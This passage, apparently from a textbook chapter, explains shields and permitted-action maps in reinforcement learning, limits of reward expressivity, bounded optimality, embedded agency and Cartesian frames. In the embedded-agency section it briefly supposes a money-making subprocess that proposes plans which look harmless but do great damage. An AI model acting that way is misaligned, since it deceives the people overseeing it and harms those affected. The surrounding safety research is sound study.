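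*Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* proves that a largest working supervisor exists if any supervisor works and the supervisor can see every event it can disable.

### Shields

A shield applies a permitted-action map while the agent runs. Cano and colleagues distinguish pre-shields, which work like an action mask, from post-shields, which work like a filter that replaces forbidden actions. Both can use the same most permissive map, and they then interfere as little as possible because they block an action only if safety could no longer be guaranteed after it.

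Wen and colleagues had already combined such maps with reinforcement learning in 2015, by first computing a permissive strategy and then letting the agent learn within it. If the strategy is the most permissive one, it contains every safe policy, so the best policy within it is the best safe policy whatever the rewards turn out to be. For two robots that only had to avoid collisions on a 4 × 4 grid, the learned policy reached the theoretical maximum from every state. On a 10 × 10 grid, computing the map took five minutes and learning took almost 13.

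Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields, under that name, to reinforcement learning in 2018. According to Cano and colleagues, these shields were meant to keep an agent safe during training and after deployment.

Replacing an agent's actions can cause problems if the agent does not find out. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a drone that must leave a restricted zone within two steps. A planner orders it to stay, so the shield sends it to a neighbouring waypoint. The planner continues as if the drone had stayed, and next orders it to a waypoint that it cannot reach directly. The shield has to intervene again, and this can go on indefinitely.

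An earlier type of shield had to hand back control within a fixed number of steps, so no shield of that type exists for this drone. Humphrey and colleagues' admissible shields always enforce the safety rules, but they guarantee to hand back control quickly only where this is possible. Otherwise, they choose a correction that lets the drone follow the planner's commands again as soon as possible if the planner's later commands help.

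### Limits on speed and acceleration

Whether a position is safe can depend on how the agent got there. Suppose a car moves along a line towards a wall at position 6, and the distance it moves can change by at most one position from one step to the next. If it is parked at position 5, it can stay there. If it has just moved from position 3 to position 5, it must move at least one more position, so it hits the wall.

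"Higher-order" in the title of Cano and colleagues' paper refers to limits on such changes. With a time step of 1, and with sₜ for the position at time t, the speed and acceleration are

speed = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

acceleration = sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂

Position has order 0, speed order 1, acceleration order 2, and jerk, the change in acceleration, order 3. A limit of order k depends on k + 1 consecutive positions. Conversely, Cano and colleagues prove that any condition on k + 1 consecutive positions can be written as a limit of this kind.

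The simplest method treats the last k + 1 positions as the state and solves an ordinary safety game. Cano and colleagues' direct method stores only the last k positions, because the possible next position completes the sequence. For each stored history, it permits an action if every possible next position stays within the limit. If a history has no permitted action left, the method goes to the histories before it and removes every action that might lead to it. This can leave some of those histories without permitted actions too, so the method repeats the removal until nothing changes.

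The result is the most permissive shield, and in general it cannot use less memory. Cano and colleagues prove the memory claim with a game in which the environment reveals a bit, the agent crosses k − 1 identical cells, and the agent must then reproduce the bit. An agent that remembers only the last k − 1 positions has forgotten the bit by then.

The time required is of order |S|^(k+1) · |A|, so increasing k by one multiplies it by the number of positions. If the agent can reach at most B positions in one step, and can reach each position from at most B others, the time falls to order |S| · B^k · |A|. On a 41 × 41 grid with k = 3 and B = 36, this reduces the number of position sequences from about eight trillion to 78 million.

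A second method solves the limits in order. It first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then considers speed only for those, then acceleration, and so on. It gives the same shield but discards hopeless histories early. Cano and colleagues tested all three methods on a laptop, with a vehicle on a two-dimensional grid and a time limit of 60 seconds:

| Grid | Highest order | Store k + 1 positions | Store k positions | Solve in order |
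|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 3 | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
| 20 × 20 | 5 | 46.5 s | 5.4 s | 6.5 s |
| 470 × 120 | 4 | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |
| 540 × 120 | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s |

Solving in order helps when the early limits rule out many candidates. In the two largest cases here, these limits removed almost 90% of them. With a higher top speed and looser limits on the largest grid, they removed almost none, and all three methods ran out of time.

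In simulations, vehicles with higher-order shields avoided high speeds and sharp turns, while those with only lower-order shields tended to finish sooner.

### If the model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on T, the model of what each action can lead to. If the floor at 2 is also slippery but T does not include this, the corridor map lets the robot stay at 2, where it can slide to 3 and then into the pit. Humphrey and colleagues concede that no designer can foresee every unexpected behaviour. Cano and colleagues claim their guarantee only for the chosen finite model and leave the effect on a vehicle's continuous motion for future work.

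The most permissive map is also the most vulnerable to such errors, because it lets the robot go up to the edge of the winning region, where a small mistake about the floor is enough to make the robot unsafe. Cano and colleagues suggest future shields that would interfere more to keep a margin of safety.

A designer can build the uncertainty into T. In Cano and colleagues' tests, for example, the environment may push the vehicle off course. But each added possibility can reduce the set of permitted actions. If any action at 2 might end at 3, the algorithm removes 2 as well, and the robot is no longer permitted to go right at 1. If the robot might slip one position to the right anywhere, the algorithm removes every state and no safe map exists.

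Another reply is that a shield needs no model of the agent, so it can protect a system that is too large to verify or that keeps learning, as Humphrey and colleagues point out. It also needs to model only the parts of the environment that matter for its requirements, which for the drone means mainly a map of which waypoints are connected. But with such a limited model, the shield guarantees only that the commands are safe, and a strong wind could still blow the drone into the restricted zone.

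*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the models to develop shields that remain safe when observations arrive late, and tests them in a driving simulator. The thesis also uses probabilistic shields for automated parking, with a model of how likely each movement of the car and of a pedestrian is. These shields can distinguish a remote danger from an immediate one, but the designer has to get the probabilities right as well as the list of possible outcomes.

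A list of possible outcomes is easy to refute. If the robot's log records a move from 2 to 3 after it chose "stay", T is wrong and the designer has to compute the map again. A log without such a move does not prove that T is right, especially if the robot has rarely been at 2.

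## Constraints that no list of permitted actions can express

A permitted-action map restricts a policy's action at each percept separately, so what the agent does at one percept doesn't change what it may do at the others. The map therefore can't express the many ordinary requirements that make the permitted actions at one percept depend on what the agent does at another.

Suppose a program at the warehouse handles late orders. It receives one of two percepts, an order from Ames or an order from Brook, and accepts or refuses the order. The manager requires only that the program treat the two customers alike, so it may accept both or refuse both. A map that allows both of these policies has to permit both answers to each customer, which means it also allows the program to accept Ames and refuse Brook.

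### A test for product form

The policies here are deterministic and memoryless, and the set P of percepts is finite. A set of policies has product form if it contains exactly the policies that comply with some permitted-action map. A splice of two policies follows one of them at some percepts and the other at the rest. A non-empty set of policies has product form exactly when every splice of two policies in the set is also in the set.

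One direction of the proof assumes that the set has product form. Every entry of a splice then comes from a policy that complies with the map, so the map permits every entry and the splice complies too.

For the other direction, suppose a set S contains all its splices. Let K(p) be the set of actions that policies in S pick at p:

K(p) = { π(p) : π ∈ S }

Every policy in S complies with K, so we only need to show that every policy f that complies with K is in S. Number the percepts p₁, …, pₙ. By the definition of K, for each pᵢ there is a policy πᵢ in S that picks the same action as f at pᵢ. Start with g₁ = π₁, which agrees with f at p₁. Let g₂ follow g₁ at p₁ and π₂ everywhere else. Then g₂ agrees with f at p₁ and p₂, and it is in S because it is a splice of two policies in S. Repeating this step for each remaining percept gives a policy gₙ in S that agrees with f at every percept, so f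 is in S.

Suppose a program must either accept both late orders or refuse both. Splicing a program that accepts both with one that refuses both gives a program that accepts one customer's order and refuses the other's. This spliced program breaks the rule, so no map from perceptions to permitted actions can express the rule.

Even then, K is useful as the strictest map that allows every policy in S. A designer can use K and allow some unacceptable policies, or choose a stricter map and exclude some acceptable ones. For Ames and Brook, K allows all four policies. To allow only acceptable policies, the designer must choose in advance whether to accept both customers or refuse both.

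*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar operation to describe learning. After each history, a learning rule picks one agent from a set of base agents, and the learner does what that agent would do. If the base agents are deterministic, this can produce exactly the learners that comply with K, with histories in place of percepts.

The splicing test works only when there are finitely many percepts. If there are infinitely many, the set of policies that pick "go" at only finitely many of them passes the test, because splicing any two of these policies gives another policy in the set. But K permits "go" at every percept, so it also allows the policy that always goes, which is outside the set. "Eventually" requirements have no largest map for a similar reason.

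### How many sets of policies are missing

Each percept has 2^|A| − 1 possible non-empty sets of permitted actions, and different maps allow different sets of policies. The number of sets with product form is therefore

(2^|A| − 1)^|P|

There are |A|^|P| policies, so the number of non-empty sets of policies is

2^(|A|^|P|) − 1

The second number grows much faster:

| Percepts | Actions | Sets with product form | All non-empty sets |
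|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 255 |
| 3 | 3 | 343 | 134,217,727 |

The last row applies to the warehouse robot. Most of its 134 million sets correspond to no rule that anyone would want to state, so the count exaggerates how often maps fall short in practice. But with two percepts and two actions, all six missing sets are easy to put into words:

| Acceptable policies | Requirement |
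|---|---|
| accept both, refuse both | give both customers the same answer |
| accept only Ames, accept only Brook | accept exactly one |
| all except "accept both" | accept at most one |
| all except "refuse both" | accept at least one |
| all except "accept only Brook" | accept Brook only if you would accept Ames |
| all except "accept only Ames" | accept Ames only if you would accept Brook |

### What memory can fix

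Suppose Ames and Brook both place an order every day, and the program remembers its first answer when the second order arrives. "Accept at most one" can then be expressed as a map from histories to permitted actions. The program may accept or refuse the first order, but if it accepts the first, it must refuse the second. The other five requirements can be expressed in the same way.

This method works for any requirement that has a fixed last step and could be checked by an inspector on each day's record separately. The designer treats every history as a state and every complete record that breaks the requirement as a bad state. The algorithm for safety games then finds the most permissive map. Without a fixed last step, "accept at least one" is an "eventually" requirement, because the program can always put off accepting until a later order.

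As in the corridor, the map also excludes some policies because of the actions they assign to histories they never reach, but this doesn't limit what the program can do.

Memory doesn't help if only one of the customers orders each day and the program's memory is cleared between days. When Ames orders, the history contains nothing about how the program would have answered Brook. With a longer memory, the program could treat its first answer to either customer as binding on all later days. But two copies of the program running at separate warehouses could still set opposite precedents.

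### Limits on averages

A limit on an average can make the actions permitted for one percept depend on what the agent does for another, even if the two percepts never occur together. Suppose each day's customer is equally likely to be Ames or Brook, each accepted order costs $100 in overtime, and the manager limits the average cost to $50 a day. The program can then accept one customer's orders but not both customers'.

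If the program accepts Ames with probability x and Brook with probability y, the average cost is 50x + 50y, so the limit requires

x + y ≤ 1

The stochastic policies form a square, with x along one side and y along the other. The limit cuts this square in half diagonally and leaves a triangle, but a permitted-action map can only select a corner, a side or the whole square.

Such limits define constrained Markov decision processes, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman. The agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that there may be no deterministic optimal policy. The usual method of working backwards with the Bellman equation may also fail, but linear programming can still find an optimal policy.

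For example, suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut through the packing area, which earns 10 points but disturbs the packers, or a longer route, which earns 6. It is allowed to disturb the packers on at most half its trips, on average. If it always does the same thing, it has to take the longer route and earns 6 points per trip, but if it tosses a coin before each trip to choose its route, it earns 8 on average. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an optimal policy under L such limits may have to randomise in up to L states.

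A map on histories could allow the short cut on at most five of the day's ten trips, but this is stricter than a limit on the average. It excludes a robot that tosses a coin each morning and takes the short cut all day on heads and the longer route all day on tails. That robot disturbs the packers ten times on some days and not at all on others, so it stays within the average limit but breaks the daily one.

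*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the same distinction. If a cost limit must hold at every step whatever happens, the designer can add the remaining budget to the state, and each combination of state and budget then has its own set of allowed actions. Randomising has no advantage in that case. Under an average limit, randomising between a high-reward action that breaks the limit and a safe one can be strictly better than any permitted deterministic choice.

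### Requirements that compare possible runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives a general account of such requirements. It defines a property as a set of runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its possible runs is one of those sets. "Never roll forward when a person is ahead" is a property, because a single run can show that the robot has broken it. A limit on the average over all runs is a hyperproperty, and so is a requirement to treat two customers alike when only one of them orders.

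Many examples come from security. Suppose thieves are watching the warehouse, and the robot's route must not reveal whether its load is valuable. No single run can break this rule, because checking it requires comparing two runs that differ only in the load, and no history contains both. A trip down aisle 3 with a valuable load is fine if the robot would also have taken aisle 3 with an ordinary one.

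The designer could permit only aisle 3 for both loads. This is a permitted-action map, but it gives up the choice of aisle. Or the designer could remove the load from the robot's percept, so that every deterministic memoryless policy takes the same route with both loads. That works only if the robot doesn't need load information for another purpose, such as braking. The designer could also leave the policy unrestricted and test it afterwards by running two copies with different loads and comparing their routes.

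Other requirements concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call these modal tasks and give the example of an instruction always to be able to return to the start state, whether or not the agent ever does. In a known environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and compute a map that keeps the agent in them. But if a door that used to open both ways becomes one-way, the map has to change even though the instruction hasn't. Skalse and Abate argue that recomputing a task for each environment defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents learn in environments their designers don't know.

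### What rewards can express

Reinforcement learning usually specifies a task with a reward instead of a list of permitted actions. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

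One way to define a task is as a set of acceptable policies, all deterministic and memoryless. A reward expresses the set if, from the start state, all acceptable policies have the highest possible value and all other policies have a lower value.

In the main counterexample, an agent alternates between two states and has the same two actions, a and b, in each. The acceptable policies are ab and ba, which choose different actions in the two states. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then a and b are both optimal in each state, so aa and bb are optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

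Skalse and Abate state that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when there is a map from each state to a non-empty set of permitted actions, and the set consists of all policies that pick only permitted actions. Given such a map, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, the optimal policies for any reward are those that pick only actions with the highest Q\* in each state, so these actions define the map.

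This rule holds if an optimal policy must be optimal from every state. It can fail if only the value from the start state matters, as in Abel and colleagues' definition. Suppose that, in the first state, an agent can take a prize and stop, or go on to a second state, where one action gives a prize of the same present value and the other gives nothing. Three of the four policies are optimal from the start, all except the one that goes on and then gets nothing. These three do not have product form, because a policy can assign either action to the second state only if it stops in the first.

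Conversely, a reward may be unable to single out one policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for the action a given policy picks, and −1 for any other, makes that policy optimal. But if the policy never reaches some state, changing the action it picks there does not change its value from the start, so it cannot be the only optimal policy. Abel and colleagues show this with a two-state example.

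They also consider a looser test, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. In the alternating environment, a higher reward for a than for b then expresses "choose a at least once". It still can't express ab and ba as the acceptable policies, because

V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb)

The combined value of ab and ba adds up the same rewards with the same weights as the combined value of aa and bb, so ab and ba can't both be better than both of the others. By the strict test, rewards in this environment can express the nine sets with product form. By the looser test, they can express 13 of the 15 sets, all except the one that requires the same action in both states and the one that requires different actions.

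### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an environment and a list of acceptable policies, and finds a reward function that expresses the list or shows that none exists. For each policy, it calculates how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. "These policies are equally good" and "this policy is better by at least ε" are therefore linear conditions on the rewards, and a linear program can find the rewards that make ε largest. If the largest possible ε is zero, no reward function expresses the list.

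There may be far too many unacceptable policies to check, so the algorithm considers only neighbours, which are unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without lowering its value at any step. If all neighbours are worse than the acceptable policies, a series of such changes that starts from an acceptable policy can never reach an unacceptable one, so some optimal policy is acceptable. A series that leads from an unacceptable policy to that optimal policy has to pass through a neighbour, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour and is therefore worse than the acceptable policies.

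The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the length of the list. However, a related problem in which the task is an ordering of policies is NP-hard if the rewards can take only finitely many values.

Abel and colleagues measured how many tasks rewards can express by testing 200 random sets of policies in each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, rewards could express only some of the sets. The share was clearly higher under the looser test than under the strict one, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less similar to one another. Abel and colleagues caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

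The strict test is demanding. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies and 3,240 pairs of policies. A reward can make exactly two policies optimal only if they differ in a single state, since otherwise at least one more policy would also be optimal. Only 324 pairs, or 10%, meet this condition. However, designers don't choose sets of policies at random, and many useful tasks amount to a best action in each state.

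A reward may also have to change with the environment even when the map of permitted actions stays the same. In another example, the agent has to press button 1 in state 1 and button 2 in state 2. In one environment, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other state, so the task amounts to reaching state 1 and staying there. In a second environment, the buttons are swapped, so the task amounts to reaching state 2 and staying there. The same map from states to buttons specifies the task in both environments, but no single reward that depends only on the state can do so.

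### Richer states and additional limits

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues start from preferences over what happens instead of preferences over policies. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent such preferences exactly when five axioms hold. Four are the standard axioms for expected utility. The fifth requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step, so an earlier step can weaken a later preference but never reverse it.

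The task with ab and ba violates the fifth axiom because the better action in the second state depends on the action taken in the first. It is b after a, and a after b. Bowling and colleagues cite later work that solves the problem by adding information to the state. If the state includes the previous action, the second state after a and the second state after b are separate states, and each can have its own best action. Adding the history to the percept likewise lets a permitted-action map permit different actions in the two cases.

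Average-cost limits violate a different axiom, independence, which requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The robot that may disturb the packers on at most half its trips should prefer the longer route to always taking the short cut, which breaks the limit. Suppose each option is then mixed evenly with the longer route. The first mixture is still just the longer route and earns 6 points. The second uses the short cut half the time, stays within the limit and earns 8, so the robot should now prefer the mixture containing the option it had ranked lower.

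Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals fall outside the reward hypothesis. Another response is to accept cost limits as a further way to specify tasks. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that two limits are enough for ab and ba. With a discount factor of 0.9, count the expected discounted number of times the agent chooses b:

| Policy | Discounted count of b |
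|---|---|
| aa | 0 |
| ab | 4.74 |
| ba | 5.26 |
| bb | 10 |

Requiring a count of at least 2 and at most 8 leaves exactly ab and ba. More generally, Miura proves that enough limits can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy takes the same actions exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. The number of limits needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies, which can be very large.

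Cost limits work less well for policies that involve chance. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between a and b takes each action in each state exactly as often, on average, as an agent that follows ab or ba with equal probability. Any set of cost limits that allows both ab and ba therefore also allows the coin-tossing agent, even though that agent often chooses the same action twice in a row.

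*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several more expressive alternatives to Markov rewards for specifying goals, including temporal logic, which describes the order of events. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more basic limitation of rewards. A reward puts all outcomes on a single scale, so it cannot represent a goal under which some outcomes cannot be compared. A permitted-action map avoids this problem because it doesn't rank the actions it permits.

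### What a machine can compute

Limited computation also restricts which policies an agent can have. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on a machine M if some program makes M produce the right action at the right time for every percept history:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l in L }

Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which requires only that a program produce the output eventually.

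The splicing test shows that no permitted-action map can describe this restriction in general. Suppose the machine with eight megabytes of program memory from the earlier discussion of chess receives 27-bit percepts and has two actions. It can run a program that always takes the first action and another that always takes the second. Every deterministic memoryless policy is a splice of these two, so if the feasible policies had product form, the machine could run every such policy. But the earlier count of programs showed that its memory is too small for that.

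The machine can produce either action at any percept, but it lacks room for most combinations of these choices. Likewise, a short program can store and play the best move for any one chess position. But Russell and Subramanian argue that no program on a personal computer could always choose the moves that score the most points on average under tournament rules. A program could in principle find the best move by searching to the end of the game, but it would lose on time first.

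They therefore distinguish two standards. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions, and a bounded-optimal agent has the best program that its machine can run:

f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over all agent functions f

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L

Here **E** is a set of possible environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of what happens in them. Because the feasible functions don't have product form, a designer can't find l_opt by picking the best action for each percept and has to compare whole programs. The agent also can't avoid the problem by working out how long to think about each decision, because that calculation takes time too.

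Russell and Subramanian find bounded-optimal programs for a simplified mail-sorting machine. It reads the postcode on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several neural networks, and slower ones are more accurate. A program is a sequence of networks. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current letter using the output of the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects the current letter if none has.

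If the time of the next arrival is known, the best program is the most accurate network that finishes by then. If it is uncertain, a sequence can be better. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. A quick network takes one second and is right half the time, and a slow one takes six seconds and is right 90% of the time:

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
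|---|---|
| quick network only | 45% |
| slow network only | 36% |
| quick network, then slow network | 57% |

Running both delays the slow network by a second, but the machine has an answer ready if the letter arrives early.

In simulations, Russell and Subramanian chose from 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed accuracy rises with running time t as 1 − e^(−0.9t). Performance was best at about six letters per minute, where the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same machine. The sequence's advantage grew when arrival times varied more around the same average.

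Finding the best sequence was practical only because the choice of programs was so narrow. At least one best sequence always runs its networks in order of increasing accuracy, which leaves 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. An algorithm that builds the sequence one network at a time doesn't have to list them all. The chess machine has vastly more programs and no such ordering, and Russell and Subramanian have not identified the best one.

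## Where percepts and actions come from

Every calculation so far has started from sets of percepts and actions that somebody had already chosen. The right choice isn't always obvious, because it depends on what counts as the agent. If "the warehouse robot" means the whole machine, "go" is the movement of rolling forward one bay, but if it means only the software, "go" is a signal to the motor. If a rule forbids "go" at "person ahead", the two meanings can give different verdicts. A robot that signals "go" to a burnt-out motor breaks the rule only if "go" means the signal. A robot that rolls towards a worker because its brakes have failed breaks it only if "go" means the movement.

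Someone has to define the boundary between agent and environment before the model applies. If the agent is part of the world, there may be no boundary that fits exactly.

### An agent inside its environment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters, Alexei and Emmy, to explain the difficulty. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game.

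Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, her mind is smaller than the world, and she is made of the same kind of matter as everything around her.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is dualistic. It is uncomputable, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it.

They list four features of embedded agents. In terms of percepts, actions and policies, each breaks an assumption:

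| Feature of an embedded agent | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| It has no well-defined input and output channels | Agent and environment affect each other only through percepts and actions |
| It is smaller than its environment | The agent can compare all the environments it might be in |
| It can reason about itself and improve itself | The agent's actions leave its policy unchanged |
| It consists of parts like those of the environment | The agent is a single unit with a single policy |

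A technician who swaps the robot's memory card changes what the robot does without sending it a percept. The robot also warms the aisle with its motor, although "warm the aisle" is not on its list of actions. Copies that run the same program, like the two in Wei Dai's example, are linked even if no signal passes between them.

An agent can follow a policy even if it is smaller than its world. The robot's policy is a three-row table that contains no model of the warehouse. The difference in size becomes a problem when an agent has to find a good policy for itself. Bayesian reasoning starts from a collection of possible environments and rules out those that contradict what the agent observes, but Emmy can't store even one fully accurate model of the world. Bounded optimality avoids part of this problem by having a designer compare programs, but the designer is also smaller than the world.

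An agent made of parts can also work against itself. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that wants to save the world and starts a subprocess whose only aim is to make money. The subprocess might propose plans that look profitable and harmless but do great damage. The model has one policy for the whole agent, so it does not show this conflict.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the four features are closely connected. For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the agent can contain copies of it.

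### An action the agent knows it will not take

The model assigns a result to every action, including actions the agent never takes. An agent that can predict its own behaviour may be unable to work out the results of actions it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money.

Suppose the agent knows that it will take the $5. The probability of getting some result B if it takes the $10 is normally the probability that it takes the $10 and gets B, divided by the probability that it takes the $10. Both probabilities are zero, so the formula gives no answer.

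An agent that uses logic instead of probability can fail in a stranger way. Suppose it knows its own program and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One statement of this form is "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

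1. If this statement has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The statement is then true. The agent does get $5, and the part about the $10 holds because, in logic, an if-statement with a false condition is true.
3. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent's logic is strong enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself.

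The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't prevent this. Because the agent never takes the $10, it never discovers that it would have been paid.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the $10 only by default. If an agent instead acts on the first proof it finds about both actions, whichever one it favours, its choice depends on the order in which it searches. The problem also requires an agent that chooses by reasoning about a world that contains itself. A robot that looks up its action in a table avoids the problem because it doesn't compute what would happen if it acted differently.

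### Options, environments and worlds

In the theory of Cartesian frames, Garrabrant tries to derive both percepts and actions from what an agent could bring about, rather than taking them as given. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) treats the line between agent and environment as one way among others of dividing up the world.

As Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines it, a frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function

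· : A × E → W

where a · e is the world that results if the agent takes option a in environment e. In this notation, A contains options instead of single actions, and an option can be a whole policy.

The program that answers late orders from Ames or Brook makes a small example. The environment determines who orders, the options are the four policies, and each world records the customer and the answer:

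| Option | Ames orders | Brook orders |
|---|---|---|
| accept both | Ames accepted | Brook accepted |
| refuse both | Ames refused | Brook refused |
| accept only Ames | Ames accepted | Brook refused |
| accept only Brook | Ames refused | Brook accepted |

Garrabrant's own example has the same structure, with rain or sun in place of the customers and an umbrella in place of the answer. In a frame, "always carry it" and "never carry it" are no more basic than "carry it only if it rains" and "carry it only if it is sunny", even though the first pair seems to be. Each pair can be built from the other. For example, "always carry it" combines what the third option does in rain with what the fourth does in sun.

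The table looks like the standard table for a two-player game, with worlds in place of payoffs. Such a table leaves out the order of moves and what each player knows when moving. Garrabrant aims to work out as much of this as possible from the table alone.

### What an agent can ensure and prevent

A fact about the world corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it holds. The agent can ensure S if it has an option a such that a · e is in S for every environment e. It can prevent S if it has an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e. If it can do both, it controls S.

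In the table, this means finding one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. The program controls whether the warehouse accepts the order, because it can accept both customers or refuse both. It can't ensure that Ames is the customer or prevent it, because every row contains one world in which Ames orders and one in which Brook does.

Controllable facts replace outputs. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that this removes the need to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, since the speaker can control both. The robot can likewise control both its signal and its movement, as long as the motor works in every environment in E. If E includes an environment with a burnt-out motor, the robot still controls the signal but can no longer ensure the movement.

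A single environment can take away all control. Suppose a power cut might stop the program from starting, so that every option leads to the same world, "no answer". Every set of worlds that the program can ensure then contains "no answer", and every set that it can prevent excludes it, so the program controls nothing. It can still ensure that, if there is no power cut, the warehouse accepts the order. Garrabrant's example is a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. He would restore control by assuming that the disaster does not happen, which removes its column from the table.

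What an agent can ensure also depends on where we draw the line between the agent and its environment. In Wei Dai's example, two copies of an agent win money only if they give different answers. If we treat one copy as the agent, the other copy's answer is part of the environment, and neither of the agent's options ensures that the answers differ. If we treat the pair as the agent, two of its four options ensure that they differ. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a copy may think it controls both actions or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

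*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a player and a team in the same way. The rest of the team belongs to the player's environment, and the player is one of the parts that together determine the team's action.

### Observing without sensors

A frame contains no sensors, so observation has to be defined through the options too. An agent can observe a fact if it can make its behaviour depend on that fact. For any two options a₀ and a₁, let if(S, a₀, a₁) be the set of all options a in A such that, for every environment e,

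if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e

if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e

The agent can observe S if if(S, a₀, a₁) contains at least one option for every choice of a₀ and a₁ in A.

With all four policies, the program can observe whether Ames is the customer. If a₀ is "accept both" and a₁ is "refuse both", the option it needs is "accept only Ames", or "accept only Brook" if a₀ and a₁ are swapped. Every other pair also works, because the four policies cover every combination of answers to Ames and Brook.

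An agent that can observe two facts can also observe whether both hold, whether at least one holds, and whether either is false. Observation in this sense therefore includes what follows logically from the input, whereas a percept is only the input.

The definition gives surprising results in extreme cases. An agent with only one option can observe everything, because combining the option with itself gives the same option. An agent that can pick any world, whatever the environment, can observe only trivial facts. Garrabrant accepts both results because the definition concerns what an agent's choices can depend on, not the act of looking something up.

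If E is not empty, no agent can observe a fact that it controls. Suppose the program could observe whether the warehouse accepts the order. It would need an option that acts like "refuse both" if the warehouse accepts the order and like "accept both" if the warehouse refuses it. When Ames orders, a program using this option would have to refuse the order if it accepted it and accept the order if it refused it, which is impossible.

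The general proof is the same. Suppose an agent can observe S, and in some environment one of its options leads into S and another leads out. The agent would then need an option that leads into S exactly when it leads out of S, which is impossible. So the environment alone determines whether S holds. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this result, since the facts an agent observes must in some sense come before those it controls.

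### Committing to fewer options

To commit, in this theory, is to restrict A to a subset and leave everything else unchanged. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can choose between three roads. The numbers show how much she likes each result:

| Road | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| countryside | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She can ensure a result of at least 6 with all three roads available, but only 5 if she commits to avoiding the countryside. Committing never adds to what an agent can ensure or prevent, because it only removes rows.

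The effect on observation can go either way. Suppose the order program commits to giving both customers the same answer:

| Option | Ames orders | Brook orders |
|---|---|---|
| accept both | Ames accepted | Brook accepted |
| refuse both | Ames refused | Brook refused |

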